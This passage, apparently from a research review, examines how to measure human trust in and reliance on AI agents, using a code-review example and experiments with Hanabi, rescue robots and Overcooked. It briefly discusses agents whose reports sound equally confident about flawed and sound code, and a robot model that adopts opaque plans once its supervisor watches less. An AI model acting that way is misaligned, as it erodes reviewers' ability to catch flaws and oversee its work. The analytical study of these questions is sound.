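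People decide whether to delegate before they see any output. In Patton's experiments, this decision depended on the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. The reviewer may hand the currency code to an agent she considers mediocre because she expects to do worse herself.

How often people check is the behaviour that comes closest to the reverse of trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models this with a robot and its human supervisor. The more the supervisor trusts the robot, the less likely they are to watch it, and the slower they are to stop it if they see something odd. The robot can therefore start with less efficient plans that are easy to understand and, once it has earned trust, switch to more efficient ones that would look strange to an observer. The model assumes that trust alone determines how often the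 supervisor checks, but the evidence below doesn't support this well.

Checks can also be missing from the conversation record. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records contain what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. For example, the reviewer may run the code on her own machine without asking the testing agent anything.

In the trust game, from economics, a player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending money is a costly sign of trust because the partner can keep everything. But the amount sent also depends on how much the player enjoys gambling or giving money away. If the partner is an AI, it may also depend on who the player thinks will end up with the money.

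Some researchers record sweating, heart rate, brain activity or eye movements. These signals can change from one second to the next, and researchers can collect them without interrupting the task to ask questions. But their meaning is uncertain, since the reviewer's pulse may rise because she distrusts the agent or because the release is due in ten minutes.

### Why more reliance is not better reliance

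Suppose three equally skilled reviewers each judge the same 100 pieces of code, 80 sound and 20 flawed. The first receives opaque reports in the agents' shorthand. The second receives readable reports with evidence about each piece, such as which tests the agent skipped. The third receives reports that are merely persuasive, written with the same fluent confidence whether the code is sound or flawed.

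| Reports | Sound pieces accepted | Flawed pieces accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90% | 74 | 0 |
| Readable | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78% | 86 | 1.8 |
| Persuasive | 76 (95%) | 19 (95%) | 95% | 77 | 0 |

Acceptance fell by 12 points with readable reports only because the reviewer caught 12 more flawed pieces. A company that judged the reports by acceptance would still choose the persuasive ones over the readable ones.

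Counting correct decisions (sound pieces accepted plus flawed pieces rejected) is better but can still mislead. Persuasive reports score 77 and opaque ones 74, although neither helps anyone recognise a flaw. Most pieces are sound, so accepting more pieces at random produces more correct decisions, and accepting all 100 unread would score 80. Counting total hours instead puts opaque reports slightly ahead of persuasive ones. If a reviewer spends three hours checking each piece she doesn't accept, and each accepted flaw adds 20 hours, the total is 390 hours with opaque reports, 395 with persuasive ones and 186 with readable ones.

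The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Imagine that each piece leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Sound pieces make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes to be equally wide. The reviewer accepts a piece if her impression is above some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

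d′ = z(share of sound pieces accepted) − z(share of flawed pieces accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. d′ is therefore 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80 with readable reports, 1.28 − 1.28 = 0 with opaque ones and 1.64 − 1.64 = 0 with persuasive ones. Persuasive reports lower the reviewer's threshold, but the two curves still overlap completely.

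Precise estimates of d′ need many flawed pieces. The example has only 20, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.8 runs from about 1.1 to 2.5. If a reviewer rejects every flawed piece, the formula gives infinity, so researchers have to apply a correction.

### Vary the agent as well as the message

If every participant works with the same reliable agent, an experiment that compares readable with opaque messages can't distinguish better judgement from greater readiness to accept. Researchers need to vary the agent's reliability too. Suppose they do this with six groups, who rate their trust from 1 to 7:

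| Messages | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent | Average trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| Readable | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Persuasive | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 0.5 |

Persuasive messages raise average trust by one point, but people distinguish the two agents no better than before. Readable messages leave average trust unchanged but make it much more accurate. The evidence for calibration is an interaction, meaning the effect of readability depends on the agent's reliability. Here the interaction is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 points. Researchers can look for the same pattern in decisions about single pieces. In the earlier example, readable reports did not change acceptance of sound pieces and lowered acceptance of flawed pieces by 60 points, while persuasive reports raised both by 5 points.

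In a balanced experiment with two kinds of message and two agents, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.39), so the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

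Jones and colleagues combined reliability with feedback instead of readability. In one of their experiments, an AI adviser argued for the correct answer to all of the first four questions or to none of them, and only some participants learned the correct answers. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the adviser's answer on a final question:

| | Reliable adviser | Unreliable adviser |
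|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People's reliance matched the adviser's record only if they had been able to see that record (interaction p < 0.001). On the final question, the participant had already answered correctly and the adviser argued for the other option, so everyone who switched ended up with the wrong answer, including the 67 percent who followed an adviser with a perfect record. Their trust was well calibrated to the adviser's past performance, but it didn't help them recognise a bad answer.

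### Two ratios of appropriate reliance

The most common way to score reliance case by case comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). It uses only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, and calculates one ratio for correct advice and another for incorrect advice. For example, suppose the reviewer disputed 30 verdicts. The testing agent was right about 20 of them, and she was right about 10. She switched to the agent's answer on 12 of the 20 and kept her own on 8 of the 10.

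- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / cases where she was wrong and the advice was right = 12 / 20 = 60%
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept / cases where she was right and the advice was wrong = 8 / 10 = 80%

Someone who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100 percent on RAIR and 0 percent on RSR, and the scores are reversed for someone who never switches. To score highly on both, a person must be able to tell good advice from bad.

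The method requires people to answer first without the AI's help. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a person followed the advice or had reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the first answer ethically important, because talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis is worse than failing to correct a mistaken one. However, answering first may change how people treat the advice. The reviewer would normally read the testing agent's report before forming an opinion, and someone who has already committed to an answer may examine the advice more carefully or resist it more stubbornly.

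*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and 20 asked participants to answer first without help. Twenty experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, so the scores may not apply to a professional reviewer who is responsible for a release.

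If only one of the ratios is reported, a change in people's willingness to follow the AI can look like a change in their judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only an AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

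| | Verdict only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

RAIR rose (p = 0.05) and RSR did not change significantly (p = 0.54). The researchers conclude that the highlighting reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more. They also read the high RSR in the verdict-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

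The switching rates suggest a less favourable reading. When people saw only the verdict, they switched in 29.6 percent of cases when the advice was right and in 28.1 percent (100 − 71.9) when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answer and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. With highlighted words, the rates were 38.9 and 30.5 percent. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it. The improvement is also uncertain, because switching rose by only about 7 points more for correct than for incorrect advice, with a standard error of roughly 6 if the two ratios are independent.

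### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome. Suppose the testing agent is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. Her best strategy is to accept them all, yet a measure based on outcomes would count 5 percent of her decisions as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such definitions lead to contradictions. A team that does worse than its AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, even if most of its errors come from accepting wrong advice.

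Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows what it implies. For example, in 100 disputes between the reviewer and the testing agent, the agent might be right in 45 of the 50 cases where it ran all its tests, but in only 15 of the 50 where it skipped some.

- If the reviewer always follows the agent, she is right 60 times. This is the baseline, since always following her own judgement would give only 40.
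- If she follows the agent when it ran all its tests and herself otherwise, she is right 45 + 35 = 80 times. This is the benchmark.
- In fact she follows the agent 70 times, in 40 of the fully tested cases and 30 of the others. She can expect to be right 60 times.
- If she had still followed it 70 times but chosen the best cases, she could have expected to be right 72 times.

Guo and colleagues then divide what she loses into two parts, each as a share of the 20 extra correct decisions that the ideal decision-maker gains over the baseline:

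Reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4

Discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6

The reviewer loses the entire benefit of combining her judgement with the agent's. A general warning to be more sceptical could recover at most the 0.4. To recover the rest, she has to learn that skipped tests predict wrong verdicts.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

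Another reanalysis found that an AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. An experiment like that can't show much about teamwork, however well the researchers measure reliance. The benchmark is also hard to calculate, because researchers have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right given everything the person sees. If every case is a different text, they have few comparable cases to learn from, and Guo and colleagues can give only an upper and a lower bound.

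### How closely do ratings and behaviour agree?

Patton reviewed studies that measured both trust ratings and reliance, which she calls "dependence". The average correlation across people was 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of six people. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation. In experiments that made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

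Most of that research concerns older automation. Recent studies of AI advice have found somewhat stronger links, such as the correlations of 0.24 and 0.35 that Kopka and colleagues report for two trust questionnaires. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants, but correlations of −0.17 to −0.35 within the groups that saw different explanations or none. If both results are right, groups with higher average trust agreed with the AI more, while the more trusting people within each group agreed with it less. The overall figure alone would therefore give the wrong impression of how individuals behave.

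Low correlations partly reflect crude measurement. A single decision is a noisy sign of how somebody usually behaves, and noise weakens correlations. If the true correlation is 0.5, the reliability of the questionnaire is 0.9 and that of the behavioural measure is 0.3, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.26 (0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3)). Recording many decisions per person can reduce this problem. But noise can't explain a negative correlation, except by chance in a small sample.

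Ratings can also put groups in the same order as behaviour but suggest a different level of trust. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants first talked with an AI that answered correctly always, half the time or never, and saw the right answer after each question. They then switched to its answer on a final question 95, 80 and 61 percent of the time. Their average ratings of how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation were 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5 out of 7. A rating of 2.5 is hard to reconcile with a switching rate of 61 percent, well above the chance rate of about 40 percent. One possible reason is that participants had little confidence in their own answers to the final question. They also gave the ratings after learning the correct answer to it, so they may have trusted the AI more when they made the choice.

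In Schemmer and colleagues' study, by contrast, people switched to correct advice more often, but their trust ratings stayed flat. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that subjective impressions such as trust don't necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate.

### Why people rely on agents they distrust, and check agents they trust

A rational reviewer can change her behaviour without changing her opinion of the agent. Suppose she believes that 4 percent of the pieces of code the agent writes are flawed, and that checking a piece takes one hour. She accepts a piece unchecked if a flaw would lose her 20 hours, because the expected loss is only 0.8 hours. She checks a piece that handles payments, where a flaw would lose her 200 hours and the expected loss is 8 hours. If a new tool cut the checking time to 15 minutes, she would check the first piece too. Her trust is the same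 in all three cases, but a log of her checks would make it look lower in the last two.

Having no alternative has the opposite effect. If nobody else can write the currency code by Friday, the reviewer will use the agent's version whatever she thinks of it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

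A heavy workload can also force people to rely on a system they would rather check. Patton cites several studies in which people relied more on automation as tasks became harder, but the few experiments that also measured trust gave mixed results. In one, people looked at an automated task less often when they were busier, although neither their trust nor their reliance changed. In another, they also looked less often, but they trusted the automation less.

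These results raise doubts about using eye tracking to measure trust. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because its average correlation with trust ratings was −0.31, about twice as strong as that of reliance. But this average comes from three correlations in two studies, with 35 and six participants. A busy reviewer who stops looking at the testing agent's log may trust the agent or may have no time.

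### What each kind of measure is good for

A flawed refund does customers the same damage whether the reviewer accepted it out of trust or exhaustion, so a company that wants to know how many flaws get through has to count them. Behavioural measures also don't require people to know how much they trust the agents. But these measures need real choices and a known right answer for each case, which are easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a company.

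Ratings are more useful when people have little choice. If company policy requires the reviewer to check everything, her checking rate is 100 percent whatever she thinks, and only her answers can show that she thinks the agent is dishonest. Her opinion matters even if it doesn't affect what she accepts. Patton points out that people who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for their other work.

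*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately. It also recommends recording whether people accept, reject or verify the advice, as well as what they say they would do.

The refund company could do this in a test copy of the shop by adding some pieces of work with known flaws to the reviewer's queue. For each piece, it would record how much she trusts the agent's work, whether she opens the code, and whether she accepts the piece. If she gives flawed pieces lower trust ratings but accepts them anyway, she learned about the flaws from the agent's messages, but something else is driving her decision. The company should then find out how much time she has to review each piece before it rewrites the agent's reports.

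## Do people trust AI teammates that explain themselves?

Most experiments on agents' messages to people use games or simulated rescues, because these give researchers a team score to compare with the trust ratings. People usually trust an agent more if it tells them what it is doing, but their teams do not reliably score higher. Few of the experiments can show whether the agent deserved the extra trust.

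### Reading a partner's hints

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, the deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card earns back a token, and three wrongly played cards end the game. The team gets a point for each card on the piles, up to 25.

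A hint contains very little information, so players have to work out why their partner gave it. Suppose the red pile has reached 2, and Tom points out one red card in Mia's hand. If Tom hints at cards that are ready to play, the card is the red 3 and Mia should play it. If he hints at cards worth keeping, she will waste the card by playing it now. Mia has to know Tom's convention to tell which he means.

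Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop conventions that other players don't know. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists published scores for one such agent, which averaged 24 points with its own copies but 3 with AI partners it had not met in training. A modified version averaged 21.1 with unfamiliar AI partners but 9.2 with people. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

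Siu and colleagues studied whether people would rather play with a learned agent or a rule-based one. They trained the learned agent with Other-Play, a method meant to prevent private conventions. The rule-based agent, SmartBot, follows rules its programmer wrote, including conventions common among human players. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. After every game they rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" from 1 to 7, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

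The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). In the final comparison, however, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and even thought it was the better player. Four participants did much better with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot:

| Total over three games (maximum 75) | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
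| Participant 2 | 68 | 54 | Strong |
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 | As strong as the scale allowed |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 | As strong as the scale allowed |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 | As strong as the scale allowed |

These four are not typical, since the researchers chose them for their high scores with Other-Play, but they show that people can dislike a partner that helps them win. One participant, whose hints the agent had ignored, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Other-Play also doesn't remove every private convention. Some agents trained this way use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a person could learn only by watching many games.

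The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on preference. It comes from the final question, which asked people which agent they trusted more. Their trust ratings after individual games did not differ significantly between the agents, so they may have trusted Other-Play only slightly less. Frustration also distorted the ratings of mental workload. Some participants reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

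The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play worse than the 10 novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that a partner with unfamiliar habits makes this knowledge useless. If so, an experienced code reviewer may be less patient than a beginner with an agent that departs from normal practice.

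#### Unreadable, or just bad?

The two agents also used different strategies and made different mistakes, so the experiment can't show that the readability of their hints caused the preference. A larger experiment by the same group, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), points to mistakes as another cause. In it, 241 people each played with two of eight agents. They rated each agent on six statements about matters such as teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the ratings.

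This time SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents trained with Off-Belief Learning. The simplest of these acts only on information in the game and uses no conventions, so a partner doesn't have to guess at a hidden meaning. People therefore don't seem to object to agents just because they are learned.

A team's score was again only weakly correlated with how people rated their AI partner (0.20, excluding one agent that moved at random). Participants could also press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the AI had played a card, the AI had enough information to know the card was unplayable. In games between AI agents, Other-Play made this mistake slightly more often than SmartBot (frequencies of 0.012 and 0.008).

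A move that is part of a good plan can also look like a blunder. In Hanabi, the agent can't explain its moves, so its partner can't tell a plan from a blunder. The refund team's testing agent could write "I skipped the currency tests because the exchange-rate service is down", and the reviewer would at least know it had a reason.

### Does talking raise trust?

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested what happens when an agent can use words. In their online experiment, 72 people each searched a simulated disaster site with a virtual robot called RescueBot. They had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals and bring them to safety in the right order. The robot behaved the same way for everyone but wrote messages in one of four styles, with 18 participants per style:

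- The silent robot wrote only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- The explaining robot added a reason to each report, for example that it was searching a whole room "because my sense range is limited".
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

Participants filled in the Trust Scale for Explainable AI after each of two tasks. The researchers measured reliance as the share of victims that the participant found first but left for the robot to rescue. Team performance combined speed, the number of victims rescued and whether the rescue order was right. The results below are relative effects, each roughly the chance that a random result from one group is higher than one from all groups combined. A typical value is 0.5.

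| | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Reliance | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Team performance (average of two tasks) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

People trusted all three talking robots significantly more than the silent one, but giving reasons did not raise the trust ratings further. Reasons may have affected behaviour more than ratings. People relied significantly more on the explaining and adaptive robots than on the silent one, while the transparent robot's advantage over the silent one was not significant.

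The silent robot's low rating is hard to interpret because the robot withheld useful information. Its human partners had to watch it or search rooms again to learn what the talking robots told theirs, such as which rooms had been searched and where victims had been found. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of information, all in plain English, and can't show what would have happened if the robot had sent the same facts in a code. The reasons the robots gave may also have been too obvious to matter. For example, a robot explained that it was taking a victim to the drop zone because the victim "should be delivered there for treatment". Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not have added enough.

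Reasons appear to have helped more in tests of the SAT model, which lists what an agent should report to its supervisor. In one of the main tests, by Mercado and colleagues in 2016, an agent helped people manage several unmanned vehicles. According to Verhagen and colleagues, this and similar studies mostly found that when an agent shares more of its reasoning, trust and operators' performance rise and workload does not. The agents in those studies were assistants, and someone deciding whether to follow an assistant's advice can use the reasons to judge it. RescueBot was an equal partner, and its teammate mostly needed to know which rooms were left. The refund reviewer's role is closer to the operator's, because the reviewer has to accept or check each piece of code.

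#### A robot that grades its partner

Tielman and other colleagues at Delft University of Technology later studied messages in which a robot tells its human partner how much it trusts them. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) programmed a rescue robot to estimate how able and how willing its partner was to search rooms, clear obstacles and rescue victims. The robot's overall trust in the person for each task ranged from −1 to 1. If a participant gave a false location for a critically injured victim, the robot lowered its estimates of both ability and willingness by 0.4, its largest adjustment.

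The 120 participants each played one ten-minute mission. A baseline group saw ordinary messages about the robot's actions, and five other groups also learned how much the robot trusted them. Four of these five groups received reasons for that level of trust, either during the game or in occasional summaries, with or without graphs alongside the text. The fifth saw only a live bar chart of the robot's trust. The baseline group's trust in the robot averaged 3.66 out of 5, while the four groups that received reasons averaged between 4.09 and 4.24, each significantly higher than the baseline.

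The bar chart alone did not raise trust significantly above the baseline. That doesn't prove that reasons made the difference, because the chart group also did not differ significantly from the groups that received reasons. Each style was a different student's project, so the styles also varied in layout, timing and length. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and most had a background in computer science.

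The robot's friendliness is another possible explanation. It consistently had a high opinion of its partners, so people mostly read good things about themselves. One message thanked the participant for coming over and added that the robot's trust had increased. People may have rated the robot more favourably in the questionnaire in return. Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that reactions to a distrustful robot still need testing. A reviewer who read "I no longer trust your reviews" might respond less favourably.

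The messages did not significantly change how often people took up tasks that the robot suggested. But the robot's estimate of its partner's competence was 0.66 in the baseline group and between 0.80 and 0.82 in three other groups, including the one with only the bar chart. The researchers suggest that participants may have treated the display as a guide to how they should behave, which would explain how the chart could affect behaviour without raising trust. However, the estimate follows the robot's own rules, which gave people credit for announcing where they would search. A higher estimate therefore doesn't mean that people rescued more victims. They may have learned which actions raised the estimate.

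#### When only the people talk

Trust in robots can also depend on what people tell each other. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, and each pair directed nine small robots that pushed objects to target areas. The researchers varied whether the two students could talk, see each other's actions on their tablets, do both or do neither. Despite its title, the study did not test messages from robots to people.

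Overall trust in the system ranked highest when the students had both channels and lowest when they had none, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Their ratings of the system's predictability (p = 0.014) and reliability (p = 0.038), and of their faith in it (p = 0.024), followed the same order and differed significantly. The students' sense of what the robots were doing did not differ significantly (p = 0.847).

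A likely reason is that a robot looks erratic if it suddenly turns around and you don't know that your partner has redirected it. The same could happen at the refund company. If a colleague changes the specification without telling the reviewer, the coding agent's next piece of work will look like a mistake to her. She might then trust the agent less, however well it explains itself, because her colleague didn't tell her about the change. Patel and colleagues studied only nine pairs, and the members of each pair influenced each other, so the results justify further study but can't settle the question.

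### When trust rises and the score doesn't

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) found that people who could see an agent's intentions trusted it more but performed no better. Participants played a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by serving soup. Each of the 60 people, recruited online, played 50 games of 50 seconds with an agent that followed a simple planning program. Half of them saw the agent's intentions on the screen.

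The display drew on a theory that divides intentions into three levels. In a kitchen, a distal intention might be to make tomato soup, a proximal one to fetch a tomato now, and a motor one to step left. The researchers expected the display to improve both trust and scores.

Participants who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). Their scores were no better (p = 0.370) and tended to be slightly lower. They pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up ingredients and serving soup, which might mean they wasted less effort.

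Across the whole sample, teams scored lower when the agent contributed more, and Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that working alone was more efficient than trying to coordinate with it. People who saw the agent's intentions rated it as more trustworthy than people who didn't, even though both groups worked with the same program. The first group may have trusted it too much, or the second too little. The ratings can't show which, because the trust scale has no correct answer to compare them with.

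The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", goes further than the experiment, which varied what the agent disclosed but not how well it cooked, and so couldn't compare the two influences. The researchers acknowledge that performance still matters for trust. With 30 people per group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in scores only if it was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

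#### How much should an agent say?

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024) used the same game to test four agents that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Their messages appeared in a panel beside the kitchen. The first agent never communicated, and the second only responded to requests. The third suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and the fourth acted as a supervisor and gave instructions for every step. Sixteen people played 60-second rounds with all four agents in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen.

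Trust ratings rose with the amount of communication, and so did ratings of the agent's intelligence. Opinions also became more divided. The best scores did not follow the same order:

| Kitchen | Agent with the best scores |
|---|---|
| Easy | The one that responded only to requests |
| Medium | The one that instructed people at every step |
| Hard | The one that made occasional suggestions |

Liu and colleagues explain this by comparing the difficulty of the task with the abilities of the person and the model. In the easy kitchen, people didn't need instructions and may have found them distracting. In the hard kitchen, the model's advice was often poor, and people had to work out what was wrong with it. One participant said the agent was "not as smart as me".

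Participants' preferences did not match their trust in the agents or their teams' scores. In the easy kitchen, more than half preferred the silent agent, although teams scored lowest with it. In another kitchen, teams scored almost twice as much with the supervising agent as with the one that waited for requests, but 56 percent of participants preferred the agent that waited and nobody preferred the supervisor. People can apparently trust an agent without wanting it to tell them what to do.

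The scores are rough, since a correct soup was worth 53 points and even the best average in the easy kitchen, 83.6, amounts to fewer than two soups. The game also paused while people discussed strategy with the agent, so long conversations didn't reduce the team's cooking time. In the refund team, though, reading takes time the reviewer could use to check code. GPT-4o is also much weaker than today's leading models. Newer agents might give better advice in the hard kitchen, but people might still dislike constant instructions.

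#### Telling people what they can't see

Messages helped performance more clearly in a game where each player lacked information that the other had. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) uses an adaptation of the board game Gnomes at Night. Two players take turns moving the same piece through a maze, but each sees different walls and only one knows where the treasure is. People who could exchange messages with an AI partner reached the treasure in fewer turns and less time than people who could not. Pairs of people were still more efficient than either kind of human-AI pair.

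Messages may have made more difference in the maze than in Overcooked because a message such as "I can't go left" reveals a wall that the partner has no other way of seeing. In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, so a message can add only what the other cook is planning. Similarly, a description of the refund page saves the reviewer little because she can open the page herself, but she can't see from it which tests the agent skipped.

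RescueBot's partners also lacked information, because they couldn't see what it had found in other rooms. Verhagen and colleagues did not find a significant effect of communication style on team performance, but teams with talking robots did better on average (0.52 to 0.57) than teams with the silent one (0.38). An experiment with 18 people per group can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly one standard deviation, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that messages made no difference.

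The same experiment suggests that knowledge mattered more than trust. The researchers paused each task twice and asked people what the robot had searched, found and was doing. When the person and the robot had separate lists of victims to rescue, people with a silent robot answered 18 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 42 to 47 percent for people with a talking one. Teams whose human member answered more questions correctly performed better. Once the researchers accounted for this and several other factors, trust did not significantly predict performance. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that messages help a team by informing people, and that higher trust ratings are partly a side effect.

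### Which experiments could detect better judgement?

A test of people's judgement needs agents, or outputs, that differ in reliability. Most of these experiments did not vary reliability on purpose:

| Experiment | Effect on trust ratings | Effect on performance | Did the agent's reliability vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, 2021 | Higher for the rule-based agent in a direct comparison | No significant difference | Two different agents, with similar scores |
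| RescueBot's four styles | Higher for all three talking robots | No significant difference | Its abilities did, but along with the task |
| A robot that grades its partner | Higher with reasons | Robot's estimate of human competence rose in three groups | No |
| Intentions in Overcooked | Higher with intentions | No significant difference | No |
| Language-model agents in Overcooked | Higher with more communication | Depended on the kitchen | Advice was worse in the hard kitchen |

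It is unclear which agent people should have trusted more in the 2021 Hanabi experiment. Judging by score, they should have trusted the two about equally. But a partner whose moves people can anticipate may deserve more trust in a game that depends on coordination. Lee and See similarly suggested that a simpler machine might serve people better if they can judge it correctly.

The RescueBot experiment comes closest to a test of calibration. In one of the two tasks, the person and the robot had separate lists of victims. In the other, they shared a list, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. It was thus a less capable partner in the second task, and trust should have been lower:

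| Relative effect on trust | Separate lists | Shared list, less capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Transparent | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Explaining | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Adaptive | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Trust in the talking robots fell when they were less capable, while trust in the silent robot stayed the same, as we would expect if messages help people notice what a robot can and can't do. However, Verhagen and colleagues report no significant interaction between style and task. The silent robot's ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall, and the shared list made the task harder, which could itself have lowered trust. RescueBot also asked for help whenever it reached its limits and never claimed a rescue it hadn't made, so participants had no false reports to catch.

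In the language-model experiment, the agents' advice got worse as the kitchens got harder. If people had trusted the supervising agent in the medium kitchen and distrusted it in the hard one, that would have suggested good judgement. But Liu and colleagues compare trust between agents, not between kitchens. Even if they had compared kitchens, a fall in trust might have reflected people's frustration at their own low scores.

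The sessions were also short, lasting up to two and a half hours in the 2021 Hanabi experiment and about one hour in the RescueBot experiment. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that researchers have paid little attention to how teams develop in the long term. More time together could change the results in either direction. Hanabi players scored higher in their second set of games than in their first, so people might eventually learn an unreadable partner's habits. But people who enjoy an agent's explanations at first may later stop reading them.

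Participants also had little to lose. In the larger Hanabi experiment, a player earned one extra dollar for raising the average score by one point. The refund reviewer has to answer to her company for a faulty payment, so she may demand better evidence before she trusts a friendly message.

An experiment that separates readability from the amount of information would have to send everyone the same facts. Karten and colleagues did something similar by comparing two codes with the same number of tokens, but they did not measure trust. The refund company could give one group of reviewers the report "fourth rounding test postponed" and another group "r4→P", which means the same. Half of each group would work with a careful coding agent and half with a careless one, to test whether readable reports lower trust only in the careless agent.

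## Does it help to see what agents say to each other?

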